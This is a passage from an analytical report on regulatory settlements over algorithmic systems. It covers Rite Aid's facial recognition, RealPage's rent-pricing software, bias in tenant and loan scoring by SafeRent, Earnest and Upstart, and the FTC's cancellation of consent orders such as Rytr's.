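Rite Aid was already under an FTC order throughout the years it used facial recognition. From 2006 to 2008, television stations and other media found pharmacy labels and job applications in open rubbish containers behind its stores in at least seven cities. The company settled with the FTC in 2010 without admitting a violation. For 20 years, it had to run a written data security programme, check that its suppliers could protect personal information, and have an independent reviewer assess the programme every two years.

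The 2023 complaint does not allege any more dumped records, so the order may have fixed the original problem. It did much less for supplier oversight. Since 2017 Rite Aid had shared personal information with more than 420 suppliers. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had repeatedly assessed their security by phone without keeping documents, or had signed contracts with few or no security terms.

PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose favourable reports on Facebook had missed many problems, reviewed Rite Aid and told it by January 2020 that it was not consistently reassessing its suppliers. Another reviewer, Protiviti, repeated the warning two years later and added others. But the 2010 order required Rite Aid to send the FTC only the first report automatically. It kept the later ones and had to provide them only on request. The earliest request for supplier records mentioned in the complaint was in December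 2022, almost three years after the first warning.

The new order repeats this arrangement, since only the first report has to go to the FTC without being requested. It otherwise improves on the old order by requiring the agency to approve the reviewer, who cannot rely mainly on what managers say, and the chief executive to certify each year that any serious breach known to the company has been corrected or disclosed.

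The main weakness of the 2010 order for facial recognition was that it dealt only with data security. It counted "a biometric record" as personal information, so Rite Aid had to keep shoppers' face data secure, but it did not require the data to be accurate or restrict what employees did with them. Rite Aid could therefore have fully protected its database and still thrown out shoppers it had misidentified.

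The breach also cost the company very little. In its complaint, the FTC accused Rite Aid of violating the order since at least 2017. It could have sought civil penalties but asked for an injunction instead. Rite Aid's bankruptcy is a likely reason, because any penalty would have left less money for its other creditors. Still, solvent companies would have seen a repeat offender pay no penalty.

### The closures and the suppliers

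Claims over opioid prescriptions had helped push Rite Aid into bankruptcy (Meyer, 2023, *Rite Aid ‘left its customers facing humiliation,’ says FTC*). The company planned to close 154 stores, according to the trade magazine SDM, and had about 2,000 left in December 2023, according to The Record. It filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. By then the five-year ban had run for about 19 months, so nobody will learn whether Rite Aid would have passed the tests the order required for a new system.

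The FTC's complaint neither named nor charged Rite Aid's facial recognition suppliers, which Bitzionis (2020), summarizing the Reuters investigation, identified as FaceFirst and, from 2018, DeepCam. Their replies to Rite Aid's deletion letters went to the FTC, and the order did not require anyone to publish them. A supplier could comply in full by deleting only what came from Rite Aid's images, and it could still sell software trained on other data to another chain.

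The FTC had good reason to pursue Rite Aid rather than its software suppliers. Rite Aid chose the stores, took the blurry photos, shared the database across the country, helped set the match threshold and told employees to confront people. The same software might have produced far fewer false alerts with good photos and a small local database. Banning the suppliers from selling it would have left any retailer free to make the same mistakes with another product.

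But some of the faults lay with the suppliers, or were at least easier for them to find. A supplier can test its software for racial differences once for all its customers, whereas each retailer would have to repeat the work. Rite Aid's suppliers had little reason to test. The earlier one's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the later one's alerts described each match only as "probable". The FTC's order tried to reach suppliers through Rite Aid, which had to require in future contracts that they provide the information it needed for its assessments, including how they had trained their algorithms. If every large chain had to ask for that, suppliers would probably test before selling, but a single chain in bankruptcy could not create that pressure.

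There is little evidence that other retailers changed course. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2023), which keeps a scorecard of stores that use or rule out facial recognition, urged journalists to ask retailers whether the order would affect their plans. At least one large chain was not deterred. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) reported that Wegmans, a supermarket company, had used the technology. This was not necessarily illegal, because the FTC objected to how Rite Aid used facial recognition, not to the technology itself. A retailer that tests its system and posts signs could argue that it meets the order's standard. Bedoya had foreseen that argument. He stressed that the settlement did not endorse biometric surveillance in shops and urged legislators to pass stronger protections.

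After Wegmans used facial recognition, Erie County banned private businesses from collecting biometric data. The ban applies to every retailer in the county and does not depend on proof that a system makes mistakes. Suppliers lose all their private customers there, whereas under the Rite Aid order they lost one customer that had already stopped using the software.

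## RealPage and software that recommends rents

The FTC pursued Rite Aid but not its software suppliers, whereas the Justice Department began its case over rents with the supplier, RealPage. RealPage is the largest US seller of software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. In August 2024 the department and eight states sued it under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. In January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants, which together operated more than 1.3 million apartments, according to the Justice Department (2025).

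### How the software worked, as alleged

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew private records from the programs landlords used to run their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger competition policy, noted that the records also showed what tenants paid after discounts. Landlords can look up a rival's advertised rent but not a privately offered discount, such as a free month.

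RealPage trained models on this pool of data to predict how likely prospective tenants were to apply and current tenants were to renew. Each time the software priced a building, it also drew on the pool's current data from competing buildings. The settlement calls these stages model training and runtime operation.

Other features pushed rents up, according to the complaint. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the matching ceiling. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but RealPage made doing so slow and encouraged them to switch on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. The company also hosted meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

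ProPublica (2025) reported that one landlord told RealPage it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. That figure does not show what the landlord would have charged without the software. RealPage's lawyer said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

### Why rents can rise without an agreement

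In a hypothetical example, landlords A and B each own 100 similar apartments in the same neighbourhood. All the apartments are occupied when both landlords charge $1,000 a month. Each landlord loses 10 tenants for every $100 it adds to its own rent and gains five for every $100 its rival adds.

| A's rent | B's rent | A's tenants | B's tenants | A's monthly income | B's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
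| $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $1,200 | $1,000 | 80 | 100 | $96,000 | $100,000 |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | 90 | 90 | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| $1,100 | $1,200 | 100 | 85 | $110,000 | $102,000 |

If landlord A alone raises its rent to $1,200, it loses $4,000 a month, so it stays at $1,000. If landlord B also goes to $1,200, each earns $8,000 more, although 20 apartments stand empty. Software that serves both can recommend $1,200 to each on the same day. The landlords never have to speak to each other, because A only has to believe that B got similar advice and will probably take it.

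The higher rent is still unstable, because A could cut to $1,100, fill its building and earn another $2,000. B would then have a reason to cut too, and rents would fall back towards $1,000. Shared data discourage the first cut, because B's software would soon detect A's cheaper leases even if A disguised the cut as a private discount. A price floor and automatic acceptance also make a cut less likely.

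The software's effect depends on how many local landlords use it, since tenants can otherwise go elsewhere. David Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with David O. Fisher* (2026) that the complaint described markets where the share was 80% or 90%. North Carolina's attorney general put the share at about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported. Pricing software can also help renters. The institute cites a 2024 working paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim as evidence that rents in a weak market fall faster when more landlords use such software.

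### What RealPage and Greystar agreed to

Greystar, the largest US landlord, settled with the Justice Department in August 2025, and RealPage followed on November 24. Both judgments state that the company consented without any trial, admission or "taking of testimony". The lack of testimony matters because, under the Clayton Act, a final judgment that a company broke antitrust law counts as initial evidence against it in private suits, unless the company consented before anyone testified. Renters can sue for three times their losses, but they have to prove the violation without the judgments as initial evidence.

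Neither RealPage nor Greystar paid the federal government anything. The Justice Department generally seeks injunctions, not fines, in civil suits under the Sherman Act. The table compares the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for RealPage with the *Final Judgment* (2026) for Greystar from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina.

| | RealPage | Greystar |
|---|---|---|
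| Competitors' private data in pricing a building | Banned, with exceptions | Banned |
| Competitors' private data in training | Must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Banned, unless the software meets RealPage's terms |
| Geographic detail | By state in three existing models, national in others | No separate rule |
| Price floors and limits | Landlord sets them, with as much room to fall as to rise | Only those that Greystar or the building's owner chooses |
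| Outside monitor | Three years, plus up to 18 months | Only if Greystar uses uncertified software or a court finds a breach |
| Duration | Seven years; the government can end it after four | Five years; the government can end it after two |

The age limit is meant to keep the models from reflecting competitors' current rents. The geographic limit is similar, because a model that can distinguish only between states, such as Texas and Ohio, cannot reflect how much landlords in Dallas can charge. RealPage is also allowed to train only one model on competitors' private rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

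The exceptions for pricing a building are fairly narrow. If a building has less than two years of records, RealPage can use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. RealPage can also keep using landlord surveys it conducted before September 30, 2024. It can't pay or pressure landlords to accept recommendations, and its meetings can't cover pricing strategies.

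The government chooses the monitor, and RealPage pays. The monitor can inspect the software's code and training records, which is a much stronger check than the sworn statements the FTC accepted for model deletion. But the monitor's reports are confidential, whereas the Justice Department published Guidehouse's results on Meta's housing advertisements. RealPage also has no numerical target, only rules about what goes into its software, and it could obey every rule while rents stayed as high as before.

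A reopening clause partly makes up for this. For five years, the government can ask the court for further remedies, and it has to show only a reasonable probability that the judgment has not fully corrected the alleged violations. It would need evidence on rents to show this, though, and the judgment does not require anyone to collect it.

### Review under the Tunney Act

Antitrust settlements get a more public review than the Citigroup settlement did. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must publish the proposed judgment with a statement that explains it and the alternatives considered. Anyone then has 60 days to comment, and the department must respond. The judge can enter the judgment only after finding that it is in the public interest. In making that finding, the judge must consider whether the terms are ambiguous, how the judgment affects competition and whether the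 public would benefit from a trial.

Judges have read the act narrowly, asking whether a settlement is "within the reaches of the public interest" rather than whether it is the best one available. That is close to the deference Judge Rakoff had to show the SEC. The main difference is that objections and answers go on the public record.

The department received eight comments on the RealPage judgment, compared with one on an earlier settlement with the landlord Cortland. The American Antitrust Institute raised three main problems.

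The judgment bans data from properties whose owner is different from the owner of "a Subject Property", defined as a property that gets recommendations from the software. The institute feared that RealPage could treat all its customers' buildings as subject properties and keep sharing data among them, though it conceded that other wording pointed the other way. RealPage would probably lose if it argued for that reading, because the department has stated that recommendations must rest on the owner's own private data or public data, and a judge can enforce the terms according to their purpose even where the wording is unclear. However, the institute recalled that the government had spent years arguing with Ticketmaster over a settlement it thought was unambiguous.

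Landlords can also enter private information about their competitors into the software. The institute thought RealPage could use this information both to train models and to price buildings, but the proposed judgment bans its use in training. RealPage also cannot pass the information on to other landlords. A gap remains in concentrated markets, where three landlords could swap figures and each enter the others' plans. The swap might itself be illegal, but the government would have to discover it.

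The most serious objection is that competing landlords can still follow the same pricing rules. The institute argued that RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to everyone in a city, and landlords who expected their rivals to get the same advice could safely raise rents by 10%. In the two-landlord example, banning shared data makes it easier for A to cut its rent unnoticed, but the software can still recommend $1,200 to both. Being free to reject the advice helps only if landlords do so, and a recommended rent can influence even a landlord who doesn't accept it in full.

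The institute asked the department to clarify the terms and to track rents in the affected markets. The Justice Department defended the judgment in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the department told the court the deal fully resolved the issues. Judge William Osteen had already approved the Greystar judgment on March 2, with a one-paragraph finding on the public interest that did not discuss any comments. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on May 19 that a judge had since approved RealPage's judgment.

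### Did the settlement approve the practice?

One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Some reactions fit that claim. RealPage welcomed the "clarity and stability" the agreement brought, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. A note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*, presented the terms as guidance for pricing tools generally.

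The Greystar judgment is better evidence. It bans Greystar from using software trained on other owners' private data but exempts any product that meets RealPage's looser terms. Other vendors can certify to Greystar that their software meets either standard, so RealPage's terms became an approved standard for every company that sells pricing software to the country's largest landlord. WSOC-TV reported that Greystar promised in a separate settlement with the states not to set rents with RealPage's software, but that would not stop it from buying a competitor's product that meets the same terms. The definitions may loosen further. Under a proposed judgment for the landlord Willow Bridge, filed in July 2026, being available only by paid subscription does not by itself make information private.

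The argument for the settlement is that it covers everything the department would have sought to prohibit if it had won at trial, which was sharing private data, features that align prices and discussions of pricing strategy at RealPage's meetings. A loss at trial would have left the software as it was. The settlement also gave RealPage 180 days from the court's interim order to change most of its data use and features, so the changes were probably due by mid-2026, less than two years after the suit began. The states' case against RealPage was still going in May 2026.

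The settlement left the public without a ruling. A trial might have decided whether competitors break the law when they follow a common algorithm that uses no shared private data, and a government win would have given renters a finding to use in their own suits. The claim that the settlement entrenches harmful practices is therefore weak for live data sharing, which it bans, and much stronger for common recommendations, which it allows to continue under a monitor. The department wrote that the settlement's limits depended on the facts of this industry, so other companies can't be sure it would accept the same terms from them.

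### The states, the renters and the bans

Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million. It manages more than 820,000 apartments, according to Courthouse News, so the payment comes to about $8.50 per apartment. The amount per apartment in those nine states is higher, because many of the apartments are elsewhere. Still, a rent increase of $10 a month across all of them would bring in more than $7 million in one month, though most of that would go to the buildings' owners, who hire Greystar to manage them. LivCor, which belongs to the investment firm Blackstone, also agreed to pay the nine states $7 million while denying wrongdoing. The judge approved that settlement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

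Renters have obtained more through their own lawsuits. Bisnow's *RealPage, Landlords Say DOJ Trying To Improperly Expand Antitrust Law* reported that they filed more than 30 suits after ProPublica's 2022 investigation of the software, and that a federal court in Nashville combined them. In 2025, 26 property companies offered renters a settlement of more than $141 million, of which Greystar agreed to pay $50 million. Like AXA Rosenberg's clients, the renters settled without an admission or a court finding.

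Some governments have banned such software instead of negotiating over its inputs. San Francisco's 2024 ban covers tools that use competitors' private data. Its terms are close to the federal ones but apply to every vendor in the city. New York's 2025 state law goes further, covering software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents, whether or not the data are private. It therefore also restricts the use of aged training data, which the federal judgment allows. RealPage sued to block the law on free speech grounds. A consent judgment avoids that kind of challenge, as Meta's settlement with the states did.

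No published study appears to have measured rents since the software changed. It may be too early to do so, because most leases run for a year and many tenants will not have renewed yet. The starting date is also unclear, because the department's filings imply that RealPage stopped feeding new survey data into its software in September 2024, about five weeks after the suit, and some landlords may have dropped the software during the litigation. A useful study would compare cities where many landlords used the software with cities where few did, and account for new construction, which can also lower rents.

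## Tenant and loan scoring: SafeRent, Earnest and Upstart

Landlords and lenders use software to score applicants, then use the scores to decide whom to accept and on what terms. Three companies have agreed to change how they score people, but none admitted breaking the law. SafeRent, which screens tenants, settled a class action in 2024, and Earnest, a student lender, settled with the Massachusetts attorney general in 2025. Upstart, an online lending platform, was not sued, but it agreed in 2020 to let outside reviewers test its model after two advocacy groups complained.

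### SafeRent and housing vouchers

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black renters with housing vouchers, sued SafeRent in May 2022. They alleged that landlords in Massachusetts had turned them down because of their SafeRent scores. A voucher is a public rent subsidy that the housing authority pays directly to the landlord. It covers more than 73% of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented Louis and Douglas.

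SafeRent turns an applicant's data into a three-digit score, compares it with a threshold set by the landlord, and recommends accepting, accepting with conditions or declining. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024) alleges that the formula relied heavily on debts unrelated to renting and gave no credit for housing vouchers, which led landlords to reject voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic ones, at a higher rate. If a voucher covered 73% of a $2,000 monthly rent, the tenant would have to pay only $540. Under such a formula, an applicant with unpaid credit card bills would still get the same score with the voucher as without it.

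SafeRent argued that the housing discrimination laws do not apply to screening companies, since landlords make the final decision. The federal government filed a statement in the case in January 2023, and in July Judge Angel Kelley let the housing claims go ahead but dismissed a claim under the state's consumer protection law. She decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a case against a screening company. Other tenants can cite that ruling but not the settlement, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from offering as evidence that the allegations are true.

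The two sides went to mediation before the main exchange of evidence. SafeRent gave the tenants' lawyers documents on how it calculates the score, but only the lawyers could read them.

### What SafeRent paid and what it had to stop

SafeRent agreed to put $1,175,000 into a fund for tenants and to pay their lawyers up to $1.1 million more. It had records of more than 18,000 Massachusetts applications that scored too low for an "accept" recommendation. The company did not record race or vouchers, so it had to estimate how many applicants had a claim, and its estimate was 3,300 to 4,200 people. If all of them had claimed, the average payment after administrative costs and awards to the two lead plaintiffs would have been about $240 to $320. Claimants shared the fund, so the actual payments depended on how many people claimed. A person who qualified both as a voucher holder and as a Black or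 Hispanic voucher holder got one and a half shares.

These sums are small compared with the cost of losing a flat. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reported that Louis eventually found another home for $200 more a month. A $320 payment would cover that difference for less than two months.

The changes to the product matter more. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) bars SafeRent for five years from including a score or recommendation in any report from its "affordable" model, which many landlords use for voucher holders. To get a score from its other two models, landlords must certify that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can still send the underlying records.

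SafeRent can offer a new tenant score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation that both sides accept, finds it valid for them. The settlement requires SafeRent to show that a score works before selling it, whereas in court the tenants would have had to show that the score did harm. This condition is stricter than the one in Rite Aid's order, which let the company test its own future systems. However, the agreement sets no numerical standard for validity and does not require anyone to publish the result.

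The SafeRent settlement has two gaps. SafeRent doesn't have to check what landlords certify, so a landlord who wrongly denies that an applicant has a voucher still gets a score, and the applicant may never find out. SafeRent can also pass on ordinary credit scores, such as FICO, as long as it names the supplier. Those scores predict whether someone will repay borrowed money, so they too reflect debts unrelated to rent and take no account of a voucher. A landlord who switches to a FICO cut-off could reject many of the same people. The settlement removed SafeRent's recommendation, an important change for landlords who followed it automatically, but left the underlying information available.

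### Earnest and college default rates

Earnest refinances student loans and issues new ones. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accepted an assurance of discontinuance from the company instead of suing it, and filed the agreement in court. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* includes the allegations, Earnest's denial of them, and the terms.

The main allegation about the software concerns the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used this rate in scoring applicants, and a higher score brought a better interest rate. If two applicants had the same income and payment history, but 4% of borrowers from one's college defaulted and 14% from the other's, the second would lose points because of other people's defaults. The attorney general alleged that Black and Hispanic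 applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points this way, and to face rejection or worse terms as a result. The agreement does not include approval rates or the number of people affected.

Earnest allegedly designed its model for new loans, in whole or in part, to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018 its staff could override the refinancing model, for example to give a discount to someone with a job at a leading law firm. A model trained to copy such decisions can preserve a bias even after the company deletes the variable that caused it. Earnest also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact and, until June 2023, automatically rejected applicants without a green card.

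Earnest's rejection letters made this harder to detect. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, but Earnest's staff picked the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out the educational factors. An applicant whose college had counted against them could therefore receive a letter that gave other reasons.

Earnest paid $2.5 million to the state, which the attorney general may spend on affected borrowers or on other lawful purposes. It also accepted detailed duties:

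- no model may use the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank, and the automatic rule on green cards must go;
- Earnest must test its models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a new model or a credible complaint from staff;
- it must keep an inventory of its models, with the training data, the parameters, the dates of use and the test results;
- an internal team must oversee the algorithms and answer staff concerns about bias;
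- rejection letters must give accurate reasons, and Earnest must have methods to ensure that its models are interpretable.

The inventory would let an investigator trace a biased model back to its data, and the FTC's order to Everalbum lacked such a record. Accurate letters could also make detection more likely, since applicants could see what had counted against them.

The ban on variables is weaker than it looks. It came almost eight years after Earnest removed the default rate from its refinancing model, and it covers only two measures of a college. A lender could still use the average income of a college's graduates, which may differ by race and class in similar ways. The annual tests should catch such a substitute, but the agreement doesn't specify how large a gap between groups would count as a failure. Earnest has to "test, monitor, train, retrain, or otherwise modify" its models to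 comply with the law, and it initially decides for itself whether they do.

The agreement states that it is not an approval of Earnest's practices, and Earnest may not claim otherwise. This guards against the settlement serving as approval of a modified practice. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a law firm's note, presents the case as an example of states acting while the federal government scaled back enforcement.

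### How Upstart's reviewers measured disparity

Upstart's model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, and the company's partner banks and investors use the results to approve and price loans. The model considers education as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were paying more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores. It also adjusted its data on graduates' incomes so that colleges with mostly minority students were, on average, equal to the rest.

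That December Upstart reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation. Under the agreement, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax was to test whether the model harmed any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict as well (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Two firms of data specialists worked with Relman Colfax.

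The reviewers' main measure was the disparity ratio, which they called the adverse impact ratio:

disparity ratio = approval rate of one group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. Equal approval rates would give a ratio of 1. The ratio compares final decisions, whereas the variance measure in Meta's housing settlement compared the audience an ad reached with the audience it could have reached.

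The reviewers looked for an alternative model whenever the ratio fell below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. Employment regulators have long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb. Relman Colfax said a stricter threshold makes sense for an automated model, because a modeller can change the inputs and measure the effect precisely. For interest rates, the reviewers divided the gap between the groups' average rates by the spread of rates across all applicants, and investigated results above 0.30.

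Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know their applicants' race, so the reviewers used estimates that Upstart supplied and also used in its own tests. These came from the same surname-and-address method that Meta used, but Meta assigned each person to one group, while the reviewers counted someone with an even chance of being Black or white as half a person in each. The reviewers chose not to adjust for credit history at this stage because that would have hidden any disparity credit history causes, and they wanted to find out whether another model could avoid that disparity.

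### The search for a less discriminatory model

To find alternatives, the reviewers dropped different combinations of variables from Upstart's model, retrained it with new settings each time, and calculated its accuracy and disparity ratios. An alternative was unacceptable if it created a significant new disparity or became much less accurate for another group.

Accuracy was the difficult condition. Upstart measures it with an error score, where lower is better. It trains the model on four fifths of its past loans, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until each fifth has been tested. The reviewers calculated that the average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. They reasoned that Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty in its own model, so an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher should serve the business equally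 well.

In this invented example, the lender has 10,000 Black applicants and 10,000 white applicants.

| | Current model | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Black applicants approved | 40% | 43.5% | 47% |
| Disparity ratio | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Average error | 500 | 505 | 515 |
| Extra Black applicants approved | – | 350 | 700 |
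| Within the 10-point limit? | – | Yes | No |

Under the reviewers' rule, alternative A would replace the current model. This would close about a third of the approval gap, though the ratio would still be below 0.90. Alternative B would close more of the gap, but it loses too much accuracy.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reported a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in three quarters of 2021 and 2022. The reviewers found no significant gap in interest rates and no evidence that any single variable stood in for race, though they could not rule out that combinations of variables did. One alternative, Model 2, raised the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants and had an error only 4.8 points higher. Another, Model 4, brought every group to at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points higher, so the reviewers would not recommend it.

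They could not recommend Model 2 either, because Upstart updated its own model before they had finished. Instead they asked Upstart to apply their method to each future version. This problem will recur whenever a slow outside review covers a model that changes often, so requiring the company to run the search before each update is sensible.

### Where Upstart disagreed

By the time the review ended in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a search for alternatives before updates. It refused the 10-point rule, and neither side could persuade the other.

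Upstart tests two models on the same batches of loans and compares their errors in each batch. If alternative A's error were 3 to 7 points higher than the current model's in every batch, Upstart would conclude that A is reliably less accurate and reject it. Each model's error varies much more than that from batch to batch, but a batch of unusual loans raises the error of both models, so the variation cancels out when Upstart compares them.

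Upstart has the better statistical argument. The reviewers' limit measures how much results vary between batches, so it is a poor guide to the effect of losing a point of accuracy. The limit also shrinks as the number of batches grows. The reviewers calculated that it would be closer to 5 points with the 15 or more batches Upstart uses, and Model 2 would only just have met that.

The reviewers argued more convincingly that a reliable difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, they trained two models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The test was imperfect because they had used later data to choose which variables to drop. Another, practical objection to Upstart's position is that a company tunes its model to do as well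 as possible on its chosen measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warned that if the alternative must match the company's model exactly, even elaborate testing "risks simply becoming window-dressing".

A limit in dollars would have addressed both arguments. The reviewers estimated that Model 2 would lead 3.7% more applicants to take up a loan, which would increase Upstart's fees, but would reduce banks' and investors' profit on the loans by 3.6%. For Model 4, the figures were 10.5% and 12.2%. These estimates assume that the current model's predictions are correct, although the reviewers knew it overpredicted defaults. But they express the dispute in terms that a court or a lender could weigh. They also explain Upstart's caution, because it depends on investors who could take their money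 elsewhere.

Upstart had developed its own technique for reducing disparities but, citing operating costs, planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. The reviewers did not verify the technique. Upstart also proposed a special lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, but the two advocacy groups and the reviewers declined to endorse it. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called the gap in approvals "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

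### The six questions

| | SafeRent | Earnest | Upstart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the facts established? | No; the company denied wrongdoing | No; the company denied the allegations | Partly; reviewers measured a disparity but made no legal finding |
| Money against gain | $1.175m for tenants; gain unknown | $2.5m to the state; gain unknown | No penalty |
| Did the system have to change? | Yes; no score for voucher holders without validation | Yes; two variables and one rule banned | No; the company could refuse recommendations |
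| Who checked, and against what? | An outside body, but only for a new score | Earnest, against the law in general | Outside reviewers, against a ratio of 0.90 |
| Cost of a breach | Return to the same judge; no set penalty | Notice, talks, then court; no set penalty | Bad publicity |
| Duration | Five years, to about early 2030 | Reports until about 2029; no end date for the bans | December 2020 to March 2024 |

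The case with the strongest measurement was not the one with the strongest power to compel a change. Upstart's reviewers had the data to show how a better model would perform, but could only recommend that the company adopt it. The tenants' lawyers can take SafeRent back to court, but the settlement gives nobody a continuing right to test the scores it sells for other applicants. Massachusetts could combine measurement with enforcement, because the attorney general can demand Earnest's raw data on the state's borrowers and can go to court. Whether it does will depend on the office's staff and priorities, since the agreement does not require an outside reviewer.

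### What outsiders cannot know

Upstart's case produced by far the most public information, in four reports over three years, but the published versions omit the disparity ratios. Readers can tell that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but not how far below. They also can't tell how Upstart calculates its error score, or whether it has ever replaced a model with a less discriminatory one. The review ended with the final report, so nobody outside the company has published a test of the models it has used since.

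Earnest's first compliance report was due by about June 2026, and the attorney general must keep the company's confidential information secret. The agreement does not require either side to publish the reports or the test results. The public record on SafeRent includes its promises, but not how many landlords certify that applicants have no voucher, how many have switched to ordinary credit scores, or whether voucher holders now get more homes. SafeRent itself may not know whether they do, because it did not record who had a voucher.

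Researchers could test Meta's housing system by buying advertisements, but they cannot calculate a lender's approval rates without its application data. Federal law already requires mortgage lenders to report data on individual loans, including applicants' race. Upstart, the two advocacy groups and the reviewers jointly recommended a similar public database for credit cards and personal, car and student loans. Anyone could use it to estimate a lender's disparity ratio, even for a lender that had never settled a case.

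## Consent orders cancelled by the government

The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest will matter only as long as the attorney general's office chooses to enforce it. In 2025 the federal government, which had been neglecting its past settlements, began to cancel them. It ended or weakened more than two dozen, some less than a year old, and in several cases the company joined the request.

### Two ways to end an order

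An agency that issued a consent order can usually end it on its own. Under Section 5(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC may change or cancel an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. It must normally give the company notice and 30 days to respond, but a company that wants its order cancelled can waive that step. The FTC also holds that it needs no stronger public-interest ground to cancel an order than to issue one.

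A consent judgment is a court order, so the parties must persuade a judge to cancel it. Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules lets a judge lift a judgment if the defendant has satisfied it or if continuing it would no longer be fair. The party asking must show a significant change in the facts or the law, or that the judgment has become unworkable or harmful to the public. The rule also allows relief for "any other reason", but judges reserve this for extraordinary circumstances. Outside groups can ask to file objections, and the judge can refuse to lift the judgment even when both parties agree.

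### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sells a generative AI writing service that had 43 functions, including one that wrote testimonials and reviews. A subscriber entered a few keywords, chose a tone and got up to three drafts. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the drafts often contained specific details that the subscriber had not supplied, and that the function's only likely use was to produce fake reviews. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts.

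The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive the public, and that the service was unfair because it was likely to cause substantial harm without enough benefit to outweigh it. Rytr settled. The final order, dated December 16, 2024, barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts. She also thought an honest customer could benefit from a first draft that prompted new ideas. More broadly, she objected that agencies use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, and that other companies then change their behaviour to fit. She worried that untested allegations could bind an innocent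 company, whereas Judge Rakoff had worried that they let a guilty one off lightly. Andrew Ferguson, the other dissenter, argued that the FTC's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put the number under review at more than a dozen. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, set aside the Rytr order with the company's consent. *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, noted that the FTC rarely sets aside an order unless the company has petitioned for it.

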